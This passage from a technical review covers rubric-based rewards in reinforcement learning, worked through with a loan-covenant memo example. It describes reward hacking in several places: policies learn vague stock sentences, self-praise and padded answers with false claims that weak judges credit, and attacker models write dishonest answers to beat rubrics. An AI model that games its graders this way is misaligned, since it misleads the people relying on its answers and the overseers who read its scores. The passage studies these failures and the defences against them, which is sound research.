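Judges seem to grade more consistently when the criteria are clearer. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used rubrics to assess code changes and had GPT-5 grade each criterion five times. The verdicts were inconsistent for 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. Each figure comes from only 100 criteria.

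An average can hide a few very unstable items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose between pairs of answers and repeated each question many times. The verdicts on many of the 29 questions hardly changed, but on eight, each model reversed its verdict more than 20% of the time. In a lending rubric, one such criterion would add almost pure noise to the group's scores, and a weight of 10 would make the problem worse.

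Part of this instability comes from temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero removed that variation but hardly changed how severe each judge was on average. Each judge still consistently graded too harshly or too leniently, so averaging its repeated grades "sharpens a biased estimate".

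*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows that a judge can be consistent and still respond to something irrelevant. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o-mini had a test-retest reliability of 0.896, where 1 is perfect, but it changed its verdict on 38% of items when the two answers were swapped. GPT-OSS-120B had a similar reliability of 0.920 but changed its verdict on only 11.5%. A developer who checked only test-retest reliability would have seen little difference between the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same two judges in training and found a large difference.

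### What random error does to the reward

Let t be the probability that the judge credits a criterion the answer satisfies, and f the probability that it credits one the answer does not satisfy. A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0. For a criterion with weight w, an answer earns wt on average if it satisfies the criterion and wf if it does not. The expected gap between the two answers is w(t − f), compared with w under a perfect judge.

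If t and f are the same for all criteria and all answers, this carries over to the weighted sum:

expected reward = constant + (t − f) × reward under correct verdicts.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the gap between memo A, which correctly reports the breach, and memo D, which contains nothing useful, shrinks from 0.69 to 0.48. On average, the judge still ranks the memos correctly.

GRPO's scaling would cancel this shrinkage if nothing else changed, but wrong verdicts also give different scores to equally good memos. Real differences in quality then make up a smaller part of the spread in scores, so more of each update is noise.

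*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates the effect for a reward of 0 or 1. On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

(t − f) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. If t − f is positive, the policy learns in the right direction. At zero it gets no useful signal, and below zero it learns to prefer wrong answers.

When correct answers are rare, crediting wrong answers shrinks the advantage gap more than rejecting correct ones does, because σ also depends on the judge's errors. Suppose only one answer in sixteen is correct. With a perfect judge, the gap is 4.1. If the judge rejects 30% of correct answers but makes no other errors, the gap falls to 3.4. If it instead credits 30% of wrong answers and makes no other errors, the gap falls to 1.5, although t − f is 0.7 in both cases. The gap is smaller in the second case because the wrong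 answers that receive credit outnumber the correct ones. On hard tasks, a slightly too strict judge is therefore safer than a slightly too generous one.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to the rewards while training a small model with GRPO. The model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8 when 10% of correct answers were rejected, and 46.8 when 10% of wrong answers were credited. These losses are modest, so a judge does not need to be perfect if its errors are random.

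Developers can also estimate a grader's error rate during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this in mathematics, where a rule-based checker sometimes rejects a correct answer because of how it is written. A second model re-examines the rejected answers, and the share it overturns is the estimate. For a loan rubric, it would be more useful to also re-examine the criteria the judge marked as met, since wrongly giving credit usually does more harm than wrongly withholding it.

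### When the policy can provoke an error

The formula assumes that t and f stay constant. *The Illusion of Diversity* notes that its version does not cover errors that depend on the answer, and rubric judges make many such errors.

C3 gives 5 points for stating the cure period. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 20% of ordinary memos that omit the period, but 60% of those that omit it and include the sentence "the company should act promptly within the applicable cure period". Adding that sentence raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and the policy doesn't have to find the number of days in the agreement. Memos with the sentence tend to get higher advantages, so the policy writes it more often, and f rises from 0.2 towards 0.6 for the memos the judge now grades. A kappa measured before training would not reflect this rise, because few of the memos in that test would have contained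 the sentence.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same small model separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which cost much more to run. They used about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones, with model-written rubrics from *RubricHub*. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades had no influence on training.

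Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge and subject | Agreement | Wrong credit | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the last two columns are shares of all verdicts. Calculating t and f also requires the share of criteria that the answers really satisfied. If that share was 40% in medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 of every 60 unsatisfied criteria, so f = 0.17, and wrongly rejected 6.8 of every 40 satisfied ones, so t = 0.83. This gives t − f = 0.66, compared with 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. If these errors were random, a model trained with the weaker judge would learn more slowly but still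 learn the right thing.

The panel is also made of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested its agreement with medical and science experts on answers by older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, did just as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 and 74.5, only about four to six points lower than the strong judge on these fixed answers.

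### The exploitation rate

To see what training was teaching, the researchers compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

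For example, suppose that at one checkpoint the loan memo gains credit for C1 (10 points), C3 (5 points) and C4 (3 points). If C3 is the only one that the whole panel rejects, the exploitation rate is 5/18, or 28%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept climbing, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend.

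Some of this may not be exploitation. A judge whose verdicts vary at random also gives new, mistaken credit, even if the policy has learned nothing, and this may account for some of the strong judge's 15–21%. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of criteria it can learn to actually meet. But the measure misses some real errors, because it counts a credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it.

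HealthBench provides an independent check on the medical runs, with physicians' rubrics and a different model as grader. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Training with the weak judge therefore made the policy worse late in the run, and the problem was not just an artifact of how the exploitation rate is measured.

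Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and none involves finance or law.

### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases where the training judge gave credit but the whole panel disagreed. A language model explained each failure, and another sorted the explanations into three types of roughly equal size.

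In "partial compound" errors, 36% of the total, the judge accepts an answer that meets only some parts of a criterion. The reworded C4 could easily lead to this error because it requires a memo both to find a breach and to advise a waiver. Memo B suggests a waiver but finds no breach, so a judge that checked only for the waiver would award the points and undo the benefit of the new wording.

"Implicit-as-explicit" errors, in which the judge fills in something the answer never says, make up 35%. For example, a memo may tell the company to act "before the cure period ends" without stating how long that period is. The judge may infer that the memo's author knew the length, and credit C3.

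The remaining 29% are "imprecise verification", in which the judge accepts something related to the criterion but different from it. C1 requires net debt divided by EBITDA, but the judge might credit a memo for discussing leverage even if its ratio doesn't subtract cash from debt. C2 requires a conclusion that the company is in breach, and a memo that only calls the covenant "an area of concern" could receive C2's 8 points.

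The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general. That conclusion may be too strong, because the study compares only two training judges and its rubrics came from a single collection. Atomic criteria would give a judge fewer chances to credit a compound criterion that is only partly met, but the judge could still credit a memo for a cure period it omits.

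### Stronger, stricter and trained judges

Using a better judge is the simplest remedy, and in this experiment it removed most of the exploitation. But a judge that is strong in medicine may still be weak at reading credit agreements, so a bank would have to test the judge on the bank's own criteria. The bank would also have to repeat the test on answers written late in training, because accuracy at the start is weak evidence of accuracy on answers shaped by thousands of the judge's verdicts.

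A developer could also require several judges to agree before giving credit. If three judges each had t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 and made independent errors, requiring all three to agree would cut f to 0.008 and lower t to 0.73. That would be a good trade for tasks where good answers are rare. But real judges' errors are unlikely to be so independent, since Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges failed in similar ways. If all three judges infer a missing cure period, requiring them to agree hardly helps.

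Another option is to train the judge. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, cite work that trains a judge together with the model that writes the rubrics. In finance and law, the labels would be a problem, because if two experts agree only as well as PRBench's did, a judge trained on one expert's verdicts would learn that person's habits along with the standard. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that efforts to improve the judge still depend on trusting it.

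### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon studied a particularly blatant error they call vacuous credit, in which the judge gives points for information or an action that is absent from the answer. In their medical example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model writes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

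To measure the error, they took 1,000 answers from training that the judge had given credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one with everything that satisfied the criterion removed but the generic statements kept, and one with generic statements removed but the required content kept. The same judge then graded both versions.

| Judge | Credit kept after losing the required content | Credit kept after losing generic statements |
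|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the content that the criterion asks for lowered the chance of credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing filler did. Reading the two columns as rough estimates of f and t gives a t − f of about 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The test overstates the problem for ordinary answers, because it includes only criteria that the judge had already credited. But those awards drive training, and the judge barely distinguished real answers from vague ones when granting them.

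A single wrong award can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four loan memos deserve 18, 13, 10 and 8 points. The average is 12.25, so GRPO should make the third memo less likely. If the judge wrongly gives that memo 5 points for the cure period, its score rises to 15 and the average rises to 13.5. The memo is now above average, so GRPO makes the whole memo more likely, including the vague sentence that earned the 5 points.

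When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with either of two judges, the training reward rose, but the score from three stronger judges for its answers to separate test prompts fell.

Their remedy is to have the judge give three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. A memo that vaguely mentions a cure period might get a high first score, but it should get a low second score and therefore little credit.

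Since the same judge supplies all three scores, they add a check that does not depend on it. Before training, a language model turns the facts behind the rubric into multiple-choice questions. A small reader model then answers them using only the policy's response. For the loan memo, one question could be how many days the company has to cure the breach. The reader can reliably answer only if the memo gives the number, and a program can mark its choice. This would suit finance and law, because many criteria there concern a date, an amount or a named provision. It would be less useful for judging whether a waiver is good advice.

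The training prompts also come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact. A lender could pair the loan agreement that forbids the synergies with one that allows them, so a memo with a standard warning about synergies could not earn full credit on both. The complete method, which also revises and reweights the rubric during training, raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question set, by 6 to 20 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed judge. On the harder part of HealthBench, the gain was about 2.5 to 3.2 points. Because the method combines so many changes, these gains don't show how much the three-score rule contributes.

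### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows every bias a judge has or when the policy discovers one. Wang and colleagues deliberately planted biases to get around this. Their test environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary rubric score, called the clean reward. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

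The experiments tested four features: particular words, phrases that wish the reader well, self-praise in the answer, and a fixed format. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model, trained either to follow instructions or to answer medical questions. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, it learned to earn the bonus while the clean reward stalled or fell. In the other two, it never discovered how to earn the bonus during the run.

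The policy found some bonuses much sooner than others. In the medical runs, it began exploiting kind wishes around step 68 and particular words around step 91, but self-praise only around step 460. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, features that already accompanied good answers early in training spread along with them, while features more common in weak answers took longer. Six runs are limited evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. If it holds, a judge that over-rewards quoted contract clauses in loan memos would be exploited early, because good memos quote clauses too.

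Self-praise did the most harm in both subjects. The medical policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench after learning to praise itself, compared with 47.4 after training on the clean reward and 42.8 before training. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, some of the affected policies lost almost no points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge rewards the same features, which is a reason not to check a policy with a judge similar to the one used to train it.

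CHERRL records when exploitation starts, so researchers can also use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, including the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean reward. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears, and narrows down the step at which exploitation began. The best version found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three runs.

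All six runs contained exactly one planted bias, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms or performance on a real judge with many overlapping weaknesses. But the basic method needs no special equipment. Someone at a bank could compare fifty loan memos from the start of training with fifty from the end and look for new patterns. If the later memos all mentioned "the applicable cure period", for example, they could investigate why.

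### A signal for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge at all. They give the policy the rubric and let it write answers with the criteria in view. Then they measure how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

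The gap is normally negative because the answers are more predictable when the model is given the rubric. Suppose a complete loan memo has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it, a gap of −0.5. If training teaches the policy to cover the ratio, the breach and the cure period unprompted, the log-probability without the rubric might rise to −1.0 and the gap shrink to −0.2. If the policy instead learns to write vague sentences that the judge wrongly accepts, the complete memo does not become more likely, and the gap stops shrinking.

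In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so someone monitoring only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

For the three model sizes tested in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the highest training reward would have given a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. By that measure the benefit of stopping at the gap's peak is small, though the HealthBench results suggest that training for too long can do more harm. Stopping early also doesn't remove any bad behavior the policy has already learned.

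The method works only if the policy can already write a good answer when it sees the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, higher than any policy scored without it. A small model that cannot calculate leverage from a credit agreement would provide a poor target. The target is also no better than the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even under the strong judge, a policy could score higher on the rubric while its answers became worse overall.

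## What the rubric leaves out, and how training exploits it

Even a perfect judge would grade a memo only on the criteria in the rubric, so a policy could fill the rest of the memo with errors without lowering its reward.

### Full marks for a false memo

Suppose the loan agreement also bars the company from borrowing more while it is in breach. A fifth memo, E, reports the ratio of 3.65, concludes that the company is in breach, gives the cure period, advises a waiver and leaves out the synergies. But it also wrongly says that the company can keep drawing on its credit line while the lenders consider the waiver. A finance director who followed this advice would break the agreement a second time. Memo E still earns 26 of 26 points, a reward of 1. The same memo without the false sentence also earns 1, so GRPO gives both the same advantage.

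The rubric's author could add a criterion, C6, that deducts points for saying the company may keep borrowing. But the next memo might contain a different false claim, such as that the company may still pay a dividend, that only one of its lenders has to agree to the waiver, or that the breach does not affect its other loans. The finance director needs to know perhaps five or ten things about this breach, which a specialist can list, but nobody can list all the false claims a memo could contain about it.

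The leap-year suite had the same kind of gap, since none of its tests used the year 2000. But a memo can be wrong about anything it mentions, so it allows more kinds of error than a function that returns only true or false.

The gap also rewards the policy for writing more. Suppose a memo omits the cure period, and an extra paragraph about the lenders' rights has a 30% chance of stating it correctly and a 40% chance of containing a false statement that no criterion covers. On average, the paragraph adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, with no deduction for the false statement. Memos with such paragraphs tend to score above their group's average, so training makes the paragraphs and their errors more common. To remove the incentive, the rubric would have to deduct at least 3.75 points for the false statement, since 0.4 × 3.75 = 1.5.

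### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge by comparing its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. Three frontier models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and, separately, without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models judged both ways, so a difference in ability between judges can't explain the reversal.

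Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. On the factual correctness scale, 5 meant one or two incorrect claims and 3 meant three or four, so the typical answer went from a couple of errors to slightly more. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

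A stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not solve it. After medical training, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. After science training, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. When the judges had no rubric, even the best of the four policies, trained on science with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

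### What the criteria rewarded

To explain the result, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check that an answer is free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The loan rubric is more balanced, because C5 accounts for 8 of its 34 points, or 24%.

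A presence-based criterion can still test whether something is true. For example, a memo can satisfy C1 only by giving the right ratio. Criteria requiring specific assertions like this carried about half the weight in the medical rubrics, but most of those rubrics lacked a check on everything else in the answer.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met, weighted by importance in the rubric, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because advice to see a doctor is easy to add to any answer. The equivalent in a loan memo would be advice to consult a lawyer.

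The researchers then followed individual prompts through eight training checkpoints to separate the effect of training from that of question difficulty, since hard questions produce both low scores and many errors. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more incorrect ones (0.20). But the share of an answer's claims that were wrong was unrelated to its score (−0.01).

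So the policy seems to have made more errors because it wrote more sentences, not because each sentence was more likely to be false. Someone reading general health information might accept more errors in exchange for more true information, but a finance director who acts on the false sentence in memo E gains little from the true ones around it.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train another policy on rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors, which would have been a direct test. Other features of the training could have made the answers longer.

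The same policy's answers to HealthBench questions offer a little more evidence. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Excluding ties, on 33% of prompts the trained model scored higher on the physicians' rubrics while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. With the original rubrics, the figure was 70%. This fits the idea that a more balanced rubric comes closer to a judgement of the whole answer, but the questions also differed, and the policy had not trained on the physicians' rubrics.

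### Whether the judges without a rubric were right

The claim that training made the answers worse depends on judges that have their own biases. Judges without an expert's criteria often picked the worse answer in *RubricBench*, so the judges behind this claim may also have overlooked important omissions.

The instructions also pushed these judges towards short answers. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is nearly the opposite of what the rubrics rewarded, so part of the reversal came from how the researchers framed the question.

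On the other hand, language models usually favour longer answers, which is their best-known bias as judges, but here they preferred the shorter ones. Each of the three judges individually preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts. The untrained model also made fewer incorrect claims, although this count relies on automated extraction.

On HealthBench, by contrast, the policy trained with the strong judge improved from 0.21 to 0.32 under the physicians' rubrics, so its answers had gained content that physicians consider important. It seems clear that they also became much longer and contained more errors. Whether they were worse on balance depends on how much a reader values completeness over accuracy, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians to choose between the answers.

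### Negative criteria

The most direct remedy is to deduct points for errors. A negative criterion can be specific, like C5, or general, such as "The memo makes a false statement about the loan agreement." Specific criteria require someone to predict the error, which a model did poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. *AdvancedIF* reused one fixed set of negative criteria aimed at tricks its researchers had already seen, such as including long self-evaluations in an answer.

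A general criterion would catch memo E, but only if the judge had the loan agreement and checked every statement against it. This is often possible in finance and law, where the relevant documents may come with the task. It works less well for a claim about what courts usually decide, because those documents may contain nothing to check the claim against.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) comes closest to testing a general ban on unsupported claims. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a small set of documents with a question they cannot answer. A loan version might ask whether the company complies with the covenant but omit the page that defines EBITDA. The honest answer is that the documents don't show whether it complies. For each task, the researchers wrote a certificate that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make.

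The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. A checker, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

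The attack succeeds if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. One task required a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 20 points for answering 0.0%, even though a lack of trials doesn't mean the probability is zero. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

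The table shows how often attacks succeeded for five of the eleven models tested and for two rubrics the researchers supplied for comparison. The 45 hard tasks are those where attacks had already worked on at least two of three reference models, so only the first column estimates a typical success rate.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
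| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | n/a | 64% |
| Rubric made from the certificate | n/a | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed on the hard tasks at least as often as the generic rubric did. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion can help an attacker by revealing which false claim will earn points. In training, the policy can find the same claim by trial and error, even though it does not see the rubric.

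Under the certificate rubrics, any answer with an unsupported claim scored zero. Their perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the same certificate was the basis for both the rubric and the final verdict. A dishonest answer could succeed only if the judge missed a violation that the checker caught. The result shows what a thorough list of prohibited claims can do, but writing that list for these tasks took document searches, an automated audit and a manual review of every certificate.

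A general warning was less effective. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, success on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, before any correction for testing three models.

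The absolute success rates of the attacks depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same attacks and scores on the same 45 rubrics, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 8% may therefore be too low, though this comparison covered rubrics from only one model.

Generated rubrics did much better without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers. In the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the highest-scoring answer was never dishonest. Choosing among five ordinary answers puts much less pressure on a rubric than thousands of training updates do, but the result suggests that these rubrics usually score honest answers higher at the start of training.

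### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also use attacks to improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that does this automatically before training begins. One language model plays every role except the judge's.

For the loan rubric, the attacker might write memo E and explain that its claim about the credit line is false. The judge would confirm that the memo meets the whole rubric. A separate quality check, done without the rubric, would then determine whether the memo contains the false claim and whether the claim does serious harm. If both are true, a repair step revises the rubric, for example by adding C6. The method keeps the revision only if memo E now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three consecutive rounds without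 an accepted change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Scoring with these rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write real answers with deliberate flaws. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws.

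The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reached 74.0%. It refines criteria by looking for differences among several good answers. Suppose two loan memos both report the breach and recommend a waiver, but only one explains which lenders must consent. The method could add a criterion for that explanation, and GRPO could then rank strong memos that would all get full marks under a coarse rubric. But the new criterion only rewards including the explanation, and the method would do nothing about memo E's false claim unless one of the compared memos made the same claim.

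The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a general test whose scores were corrected here for answer length, the smallest policy's win rate rose from 15.6% before training to 18.2% with one-attempt rubrics, 22.8% with the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 24.3% with RubricArmor.

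For the 7-billion-parameter policy, *Chasing the Tail* had slightly higher uncorrected win rates, but RubricArmor won once the tests adjusted for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. It is relevant because much longer answers were the clearest symptom in the medical experiment. But the researchers did not count false statements outside the rubric, and they used general requests, with no separate results for finance or law.

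Accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off. The rubrics may have been nearly complete by then, or the attacker may just have been unable to find the remaining flaws. The attacker and the quality check used the same model, so if that model had not learned that a breach stops further borrowing, neither would detect the error in memo E. The average number of criteria barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so most repairs must have reworded or replaced criteria. This is a good way to fix a vague criterion, but it cannot cover every possible false claim.

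### Adding criteria during training

A developer can watch what the policy does during training instead of relying on an attacker's guesses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between the policy's answers and reference answers during training. Halfway through a run, a comparison might show that the policy's memos now promise continued access to the credit line and that the reference memo does not. The system could then add C6, and later memos would lose points for the promise. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models for long research tasks, also uses rubrics that evolve during training.

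Mahmoud and colleagues summarise both papers as arguing that a rubric written in advance can miss behaviour that appears only as the policy changes. Adding criteria during training can catch such behaviour, whereas fixed negative criteria cover only the errors that someone predicted. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the system reacts only to behaviour the policy has already produced. By the time it adds C6, training may have rewarded the false promise many times. The comparison must also reveal the error, which it might not do if the reference memo never mentions the credit line.

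### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but hides a new random share of each rubric from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns nothing when that criterion is hidden.

All answers in a group must be scored with the same criteria hidden. If C1 counted for memo C but not for memo A, memo C would gain 10 points that memo A had no chance to earn, and their rewards would not be comparable.

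The method affects a lead that comes from one criterion differently from one that comes from several. Let f be the chance of hiding each criterion, wₖ the weight of criterion k, and dₖ the difference between an answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding criteria multiplies the answer's expected lead by 1 − f. It also adds noise with a variance of

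f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + w_K²d_K²).

Suppose two memos each lead their group by 6 points, and f is 0.5. Both then have an average lead of 3 points. If the first memo's whole lead comes from one criterion, the variance of its lead is 0.25 × 36 = 9. If the second memo leads by 2 points on each of three criteria, the variance is 0.25 × 12 = 3. The first memo's lead is either 6 or 0 at any given step, so training should reinforce it less steadily. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method and do not claim to have shown that it works this way.

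The models were trained on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded their answers to separate test questions. The results below are for the largest trained model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Best" is its highest score from the stronger judge, and "late" is its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
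|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria mainly slowed the later decline and hardly changed the best scores. In science, even the policy trained with half the criteria hidden fell about 16 points from its peak by step 600. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have produced a model that scored higher than any of the late averages, but finding that point requires a trustworthy second judge.

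The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. Late in training, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 when no criteria were hidden. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

Hiding about 60% of the medical criteria lowered the late score by half a point compared with hiding none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of a good answer. Giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differed also performed worse than ordinary training.

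Repeated criteria weaken the method. The New Hampshire rubric has three criteria about whether the police officer could expect privacy. If the software hid each one independently with a probability of one half, at least one would remain seven times in eight and keep rewarding the same point. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. In the main comparisons, its late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent hiding. The largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy and depended on which runs the researchers used. With the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse.

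Rubric Dropout cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. No criterion in the full rubric penalizes the false claim in memo E, so no subset of the rubric does either. The experiment does not test for such claims, because both judges graded the answers on the same criteria.

For a bank, hiding criteria at random could also remove an important safeguard during a training step. Whenever the software hid only C5, memo C would earn full marks and beat the sound memo A, even though memo C tells the finance director to mislead the lenders. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention always keeping essential criteria visible but have not tested it.

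## What training with rubric rewards has achieved

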